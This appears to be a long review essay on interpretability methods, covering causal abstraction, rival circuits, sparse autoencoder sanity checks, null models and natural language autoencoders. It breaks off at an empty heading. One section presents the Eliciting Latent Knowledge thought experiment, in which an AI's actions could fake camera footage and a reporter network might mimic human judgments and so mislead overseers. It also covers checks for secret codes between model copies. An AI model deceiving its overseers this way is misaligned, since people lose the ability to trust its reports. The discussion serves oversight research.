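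Training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations that fit it. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the network learned up to four logic gates at once, then showed no further significant change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks has fewer spare neurons.

Language models are far larger than these toy networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect is stronger in language models. The researchers also trained one bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. So realistic data doesn't remove the problem, but we learn little about the effect of size because those layers again had only three neurons each.

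### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that could do the same name-completion task about Mary and John. They trained a program to select a small set of connections that could do the task while every other connection carried zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

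The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 percent of the total. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a good circuit with only three connections, and they could remove any of the three and still find another good circuit.

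The paper concludes that several mechanisms for choosing the right name coexist when GPT-2 runs normally. One of its own checks makes me doubt this. When the researchers removed one circuit and kept everything else, GPT-2 chose the right name only about 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing, even though more than 90 percent of the other circuit remained. Either the few connections the circuits share are vital, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. The search rewarded circuits whose removal ruins the task, which may partly explain the result. The experiment does show that testing whether a circuit can do the task in isolation is not enough to single out one mechanism.

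Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested neurons in three small language models. To answer one question about *The Lion King*, the model has to identify Simba before it can reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied their activity from a run on a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, into the run on the original question. The model then answered "Simba". Across the three models, copying activity in this way shifted the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases.

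Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to shift the preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Here one explanation can cover all the subsets, and it would be a mistake to call any one sufficient subset *the* mechanism. The neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, so they behave somewhat like weights on a scale, where many different combinations are heavy enough to tip it. That would also explain the role of confidence, since fewer neurons are needed to overturn a smaller lead.

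### Any network, any algorithm

All these results depend on which networks and methods the researchers tried. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
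- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one entry to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

XOR again shows why the theorem holds. If a network's hidden state has two entries and is different for each of the four inputs, a map φ can turn the states for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Each number then identifies the whole input, so a researcher can work out any value in any XOR algorithm from the first number alone. That number can therefore stand for the algorithm's variable, while the second number stays as it is.

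When (1, 1) is the base and (1, 0) is the source, copying the first number gives (3, 4). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ turns it into. An unused hidden state from which the network outputs 1 supports the one-without-the-other algorithm, while an unused state from which it outputs 0 supports the either-but-not-both algorithm, with "a or b" as the variable. If we choose states for the other 11 mixed pairs in the same way, either algorithm has perfect interchange accuracy on the same network.

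Each step depends on the assumptions. Because the inputs can be listed and hidden states vary continuously, some states are always unused, and every output can be produced from some of those unused states. The assumption that no layer loses information lets a single number identify the input. The first network in this section breaks that assumption because it gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same hidden state. No map can recover "a or b" from that state, so the either-but-not-both algorithm can't fit. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely loses no information.

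A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. To test whether one could be found, the researchers used the same name-completion task and language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. They trained a reversible neural network to serve as φ.

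Interchange accuracy reached 100 percent on models of every size while the weights were still random. These models cannot do the task, so they don't satisfy the last assumption. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ leaves an unaltered state unchanged, but after an exchange φ⁻¹ can produce a state that leads to the right name, because the map has in effect learned the task for the model.

In another test, a small trained network received four objects and decided whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as in an earlier study. With the more complex maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. Whether a researcher concludes that the third layer still keeps the two comparisons separate could therefore depend on the choice of map.

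Training did make a difference to the language models, however. As the largest one learned the name task, simpler maps became sufficient. The model began to do the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, but by the end maps with one or two layers were perfect too. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

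### Rocks, walls and rabbits

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about ordinary objects in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every such object runs every simple program that takes no inputs. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so at four successive moments it is in four different physical states. If we label the first and third "A" and the other two "B", the rock has run the program. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him probably ran the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program's steps.

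The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. WordStar would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, while the labels on the rock describe only what the rock did. The philosopher David Chalmers added that each part of a program's state, such as a memory cell, must correspond to its own part of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as they do in the program.

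Causal abstraction includes versions of both replies, since interventions test what would have happened and φ gives each variable its own entry. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because every algorithm fits even when these conditions hold. But the theorem doesn't imply that a rock runs a word processor, because it requires the network to already give the right outputs. It makes trivial the choice between algorithms for the same task, such as selection sort and insertion sort, which is the choice that explanatory faithfulness is about.

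The philosopher W. V. Quine made a related argument about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. The linguist can ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate "same", and translating it as "belongs to the same animal as" would make the answers fit "undetached rabbit part". The change in how "same" is translated compensates for the change in how "gavagai" is translated, much as a change to one set of weights compensated for a change to another in the first section. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, however much the linguist learns about what people say and do.

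Noam Chomsky replied that translation is no less certain than physics, where evidence never proves a theory either. Gareth Evans argued that looking at how words combine can rule out some translations. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", then "white gavagai" should apply to the white foot of a brown rabbit, and speakers could reject that use. A defender of Quine can also adjust the meaning of "white", but each adjustment has to work in every other sentence that contains the word. In a loosely similar way, fewer explanations fitted the toy networks that learned several logic gates.

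### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, which depends on which maps are allowed, but they deny that every implementation explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what a system does on new inputs and after further learning, and there is no reason to expect that from a contrived map.

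They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with four objects. The circuit works out the final answer in one step. It also records whether the first two objects match, but never uses this record. A reversible recoding can combine the record with the answer to get a value showing whether the last two objects match. The circuit then appears to compare each pair and then compare the results. But to change the value for the first pair while keeping the value for the second, a researcher has to change the stored answer directly. The recoding makes it look as though the circuit worked out the new answer from the two comparisons.

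A child who learned the task with shapes and faces by really comparing each pair could also do it with pictures of arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that a network whose own representations encode the comparison could do this too, because new objects would activate the same representation of "same". They cite a study in which researchers located an algorithm's variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would do on altered tasks. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in Turkish lira.

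Sutter and colleagues' own results partly support this reply. A complex map had low interchange accuracy on names that were not in its training data, apparently because it had memorized facts about particular names. It did generalize to new sentences when the names were in the training data, so researchers have to choose test cases that differ enough from the training cases.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that such maps are strikingly hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm in the study, which copies the first object before doing anything else and never scored much above 50 percent, but it isn't true of the name task.

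### Is linearity a fact about the model?

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, and the way transformers work gives a good reason for it. Each layer reads the hidden state through a matrix, so it can use a linearly encoded value immediately, but a single layer can't extract a value that requires an eight-layer network. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to do the extraction, so complex maps are less plausible there, whatever the interpreter prefers. This limit is much weaker at early layers, because many later layers could still extract the value.

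The Pythia results also suggest something about the model, because the researchers used the same kinds of map throughout. Only the model's weights changed between the stage where linear maps failed and the stage where they nearly succeeded. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of a task.

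Some networks encode some information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. They know of no case in which a trained large language model encodes an algorithm's variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Others count such shapes as linear features with several dimensions, so the rule "linear maps only" can mean different things.

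Even a strict version of the rule allows false explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an invented grammar rule that no competent speaker follows, under which a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". Suppose a model's hidden state is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. Later layers ignore g and output "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise.

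The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) turns the man's state (−1, −1) into (−1, 0) and the woman's (1, −1) into (1, −2). Copying the first entry from the woman's list into the man's gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ turns into the state (1, 1), and the model now writes "are". The opposite exchange gives the state (−1, −3), and the model writes "is". The invented rule passes both tests, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The map connects the gender direction, which separates the inputs, to the verb-number direction, which changes the output. This resembles the subspace illusion, except that the model normally uses the verb-number direction.

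The researchers found such a map in Pythia-1B by adding a small linear step to a rotation. This case is harmless because nobody would believe the invented rule, but their other case is more worrying because the explanation sounds right. They looked for a "carry the 1" variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Given 27 + 64, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their map made such changes reliably. But when they removed the two directions it used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this alone doesn't prove that the model wasn't using those directions. Stronger evidence against the explanation is that the same method could also make the carry signal change sums by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

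They also prove that such maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions the maps can even be rotations, although rotations alone did not consistently align either task in their experiments. Requiring linear maps therefore rules out many false explanations, but an explanation that meets this requirement may still be false.

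Simplicity is an even less objective guide, because whether one algorithm is simpler depends on which gates count as basic. With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic gates, the either-but-not-both algorithm needs four gates and the one-without-the-other algorithm needs five. If "x and not y" also counts as a single gate, both need three. Méloux and colleagues also found that they couldn't single out an explanation by simplicity in their networks, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

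### When several explanations do no harm

Two perfect alignments of one network need not contradict each other. Each has its own map and correctly predicts the effects of the changes that map defines. In the XOR example, the exchange labeled (3, 4) produces different hidden states under the two maps. Someone who only wants to control the network through these changes can use either alignment.

Having several explanations is also harmless if they make the same predictions about everything that matters. Physicists can describe a pendulum by its forces or by its energy, and they don't ask which description the pendulum follows. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of mechanics that are equivalent in this way. For networks, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a given causal abstraction. Explanations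 that differ only by such a change are the same explanation written in different coordinates.

The choice of explanation matters when people apply it to changes that its map doesn't define. Suppose a fault fixes the first intermediate value of an XOR network at 0. If the network computes XOR as "one without the other", it will fail only on the input (1, 0). If it computes XOR as "either but not both", it will always output 0 and so fail on (0, 1) too. A perfect score under a contrived map gives no reason to trust either prediction, because a real fault changes the network's own parts, not the numbers that φ produces. Further training and deleting a dangerous ability also change those parts, and deleting the ability requires knowing where it is.

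This problem differs from the Rashomon problem because here there is only one model to explain. It directly challenges the claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation. A realist can still say that some of these explanations are better than others, but needs a reason beyond a perfect interchange score.

### Tests that could separate the rivals

Researchers could settle many of these disputes by choosing the kind of map before the experiment and then running several tests that it could fail. They would fit the map to some names or numbers and test it on others. They would also try maps of the same complexity on an untrained model and on a rule that the trained model certainly doesn't follow, such as using plural verbs after "the woman". If those maps score as well as the one for the proposed algorithm, the score is no evidence that the model uses that algorithm. Removing the part of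 the state that supposedly carries a variable should also damage the model's normal performance, unless the researchers can show that another part has taken over.

If two algorithms pass all these tests, researchers should look for a fault, an unusual input or a round of further training for which they predict different results, and write down both predictions before running the test. For the carry in Llama, they could train the model further on addition in another base, where a carry no longer means ten, and check whether the same directions still control it. If two explanations made the same predictions in every such test, a Quinean would say there is no fact left to find. A realist would have to name a difference between them that some experiment could detect.

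## Do standard quality scores detect an empty explanation?

In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm fitted language models perfectly while their weights were still random. The same kind of comparison can test the scores used to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If a score is as high for a network that has learned nothing, or for a dictionary of random directions, then a high score is not evidence that an explanation describes what a network has learned.

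### Heat maps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are the heat maps of images that Rudin criticized. The researchers replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backward, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases.

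Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, giving nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained network.

Some methods multiply each pixel's brightness by the gradient, which is how strongly the classifier's score responds to that pixel. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 1, 1, 0) and the trained network's gradients are (2, −1, 3, 5). The resulting map is (0, −1, 3, 0). Random gradients of (−4, 2, 1, 7) would give (0, 2, 1, 0). Both maps highlight the middle pixels because the outer pixels have zero brightness, so their products are zero whatever the gradients are. In the real experiment, people could still make out a bird in such maps after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, although the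 correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomization dropped to about zero.

Failing this check doesn't prove that a method is useless. If a photo contains one object, saliency maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network, and these maps differed from those for a random network.

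### How researchers score an SAE

Researchers count how many of an SAE's features are active on average, and measure how close their sum comes to the original hidden state. The usual measure is explained variance:

1 − (average squared error of the sum) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

Suppose the states are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the SAE produces (2.8, 1) and (1.2, 1). The mean state is (2, 1), and each state has a squared distance of 1 from it. Each output has a squared error of 0.04, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.04/1 = 0.96. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the features.

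Automated interpretability is supposed to measure how well an explanation describes a feature. A language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a short description, such as "percent signs". A language model, often the same one, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new texts. In simulation scoring, it predicts how active the feature is on each token, which takes a lot of compute. In detection, it only picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones on which the feature is active.

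The reader in all three versions is a model, so a high score doesn't show that a person would understand the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that the score depends on both the feature and the model's description of it, so a feature can score badly just because the model described it badly. The score also measures only how well the description matches when the feature is active, so a feature that later layers ignore could get a perfect score.

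### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random network:

- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
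- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept.

As a control, they also ran the trained model on a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent vector.

For the largest language model in the study, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. Among the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower, so the scores can sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. The researchers also cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

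Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differed on one measure, which used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "nature" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. It tended to be lower in random networks and didn't rise in this way, which suggests that most of the random networks' features just detected one or a few tokens.

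Defenders of SAEs have a good explanation for this. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so structure in the text survives. If a state is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where z lists the amounts, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active in the same amounts, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves, and found in toy experiments that random networks may even make such structure easier for an SAE to find. An SAE feature for "nature" in a random network therefore describes the text correctly, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

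In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that single-token features inflate the score because "active on this token" is so easy to predict. The commenter also quotes a check that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a random one-layer model. Apart from single-token features, Anthropic found features that were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and couldn't make much sense of them. This supports the view that trained networks contain more than random ones, but the average score doesn't reflect that difference, since it was similar for both. Heap and colleagues claim only that this score can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that SAEs fail on them.

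### Dictionaries with random parts

Another check alters the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each state by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

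When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Explained variance was therefore the same even though TopK found about five times as many features. The SAEs mainly found the most common features. At the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for over half of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the activity while missing nearly all of the features.

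Real models have no such answer key, so the researchers built three baselines. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction in the dictionary. The "frozen decoder" baseline keeps random directions throughout training and learns only when to use them. The "frozen encoder" keeps random weights for determining when features are active, and learns the thresholds and directions. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction change, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

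The table gives results for one SAE design with about 74,000 features, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature separates examples of a concept from other texts. The editing score measures how well changing features can make a model say, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, while still saying that people there speak French.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
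|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and in their summary they report baseline scores of 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing. But the best scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline reached all three. Across all the models and layers they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They were better on explained variance in all 30.

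The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a direction starts at (1, 0) and the true feature is (0, 1). The direction can move to (0.8, 0.6) without breaking the rule, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so every direction can get about this close to one. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the score evidently doesn't require well-aligned directions.

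The interpretability result is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because the score depends on when a feature is active, which the soft-frozen decoder is free to learn. The frozen encoder is the real test because its activation patterns are random. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, so the score did detect that something was missing, but a reader who saw only those features would not have known.

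The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs found a network's own units, training one twice should give roughly the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. The study paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. It counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features,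 30 percent were shared. On a small Pythia model, 42 percent were shared, and when nine SAEs were compared, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had excellent interpretability scores. One for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations scored 0.865, but its closest partner in the second SAE was for word fragments. A high score doesn't mean that another training run would produce the same feature. Stability was higher for older SAE designs and lower for larger dictionaries.

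An SAE's size also changes what its features represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training favors the nine because it rewards using fewer features at once. The researchers found such combinations in real SAEs by training further SAEs on their dictionaries. A feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs also contained features with new information that smaller ones had missed.

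"Blue square" and "blue plus square" can both be correct, so instability doesn't show that the features are meaningless, but it does count against treating any one dictionary as a complete list of what a model represents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defense of SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75 percent of the time on average. Removing the features that nearly always reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features were often about fragments of words, and different SAEs placed them within much the same region of the space but divided that region differently.

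Stability alone isn't enough to validate an explanation either. SAEs trained on a random network might agree very well on features for single tokens. Random dictionaries also overlap somewhat by chance, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports each stability score next to the score for random dictionaries. With little training, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5 percent of the random level.

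### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

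*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they measure its errors. They would also report their uncertainty, and run the same method on null models, which are networks without the mechanism in question. The result is a p-value:

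p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null models)

If a researcher tries 20 random networks and none scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes. At every layer of BERT, a probe could tell positive from negative movie reviews far better than guessing, but its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from the random ones. The comparison measures how much training added, so layers that don't differ from random ones may still contain the information. Words like "awful" reveal a review's opinion, and random layers pass that information along.

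The choice of null model therefore determines what a researcher learns. In a third experiment, probes used the hidden states of a Pythia model to predict the locations of places around the world. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. Because these null models kept the trained embeddings, the researchers could see that the trained final layers improved the predictions beyond what the embeddings alone allowed.

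The salmon is an imperfect analogy for SAEs. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's responses, but a feature for "nature" in a random network is far above chance and would remain after any such correction. The paper acknowledges this difference and calls passing a null test a low bar. Null models also cannot be used to choose between two explanations that fit the trained network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. It fairly warns pragmatists that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline, which DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with plain probes had.

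### Checking features one at a time

Even if average scores are uninformative, researchers can show that a particular feature is real. The commenter who blamed single-token features also describes a feature that tracks a token's position, and says that no SAE would find it in a random transformer. Lindsey and colleagues' test of Haiku's addition table is stronger evidence. Replacing one entry with another changed the predicted year exactly as the label implied, and a random dictionary would be very unlikely to pass that test by luck.

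However, checking every feature in the Gemma dictionary this way would take one person about six years of full-time work, at ten minutes per feature. Researchers also tend to check the features that look promising, and success with those is weak evidence about the rest.

The automated score can be informative in a suitable comparison. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 for neurons in a network trained to keep only a few neurons active, and 0.605 for those in an ordinary network with the same prediction error, where chance is 0.5. Both networks were trained, so the difference is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Researchers would also have to score an untrained sparse network to find out whether the descriptions reflect anything the sparse network learned.

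### What a sufficient score would need

A score designed for image models comes closer to detecting an empty explanation. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, started with bird photos that people had labeled with attributes such as "striped belly", and found the SAE features that best matched each label. They then changed one attribute in a photo, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. This score dropped to near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Of three existing scores, one hardly changed, one failed to separate the conditions on the bird photos, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

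For one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits, so some of the matches may have been coincidences, which matching alone can't detect. Klotz and colleagues didn't test SAEs trained on an untrained image model, so it's unclear whether their score would pass the check that Heap and colleagues used. The score also measures only whether a feature responds to an attribute, not whether the image model uses the feature.

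For language models, the edits should change something that can't be detected from single tokens. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a feature that only detects "dog" is active in both. A feature said to represent who did the biting should respond differently to the two sentences. Changing that feature should also change the model's answer to "Who was hurt?", and more reliably than changing a feature from a random dictionary does.

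Researchers would have to run this on a random sample of features and report how many pass, because an average can hide a large share of failures. They would also have to repeat it. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two scores in the most widely used SAE benchmark were too unreliable to use, and that others varied noticeably when he reran them on the same SAE. Korznikov and colleagues compared interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 after a single run, so noise could have created that difference or hidden a larger one.

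People can't label a feature whose concept they don't yet have. Researchers could instead teach people to predict such a feature from examples, much as Schut and colleagues did with chess, and then repeat this with features from a random network. If people learned to predict both kinds of feature equally well, they would have learned something about the text without learning anything about what training put into the model.

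## Can a hidden state be translated into sentences?

People take a long time to learn a feature from examples, and one hidden state combines many features. This work could be avoided with a verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's hidden state as input and describes it in ordinary sentences. Anyone can read the description, but there is no correct translation to check it against.

### Two reporters that agree in training

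*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. One of the system's networks predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photo of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the network would have to represent the trick somehow. The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the first one's hidden states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

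The owners want a "direct translator", which converts what the hidden state represents into human terms. They might instead get a "human simulator", which answers as a person would after watching the camera.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
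| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the untouched diamond and the open theft correctly, but they would mislabel the faked picture. If the owners train only on cases that people can judge, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. If some labels are wrong, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes.

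Rewarding answers that depend on the hidden state does not ensure that they translate it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the state only as a random seed to pick one of many stories that fit the camera's picture, so its answers would still change with the state.

Researchers trained earlier verbalizers on questions whose answers they knew from the text the language model had read. The verbalizers could therefore have learned to say what any reader would infer from that text, whatever the hidden state contained.

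### A round trip through English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to train verbalizers without correct answers to learn from. Their method, developed at Anthropic, scores a description by whether a second model can recover the hidden state from it.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs an estimate r(z) of the state. Training lowers the average of

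‖h − r(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the state and the estimate.

The researchers first rescale every state to length 1. Suppose h = (1, 0), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor turns the first into (0.8, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, and the second into (0.96, 0.28), with a squared error of 0.08. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the second, which had the smaller error. Ordinary training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to h.

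This objective doesn't require z to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to turn the hidden state at that point into Claude's summary, and the reconstructor to turn the summary back into the state. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating guesses that Claude made from the text alone, which makes it initially a human simulator in the vault example, with Claude in the role of the human.

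After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the states, by the same measure researchers use for SAEs. Further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a secret code shared by the two copies. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it can't depend much on exact wording.

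### Three separate checks

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and suggested that the model assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language, which would explain the behavior.

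There are three ways to check the claim that the user's first language is Russian. One is to compare it with the text, which was in English and never stated the user's first language. A probe can test whether the hidden state contains this information, and an intervention can test whether the model uses it.

A claim can pass one check and fail the others. The claims most useful to an auditor are those the auditor couldn't get by reading the text, so they may well fail the comparison with it. But for claims about the text, that comparison is the easiest way to find out how often a verbalizer produces false claims.

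### How many claims are true of the text

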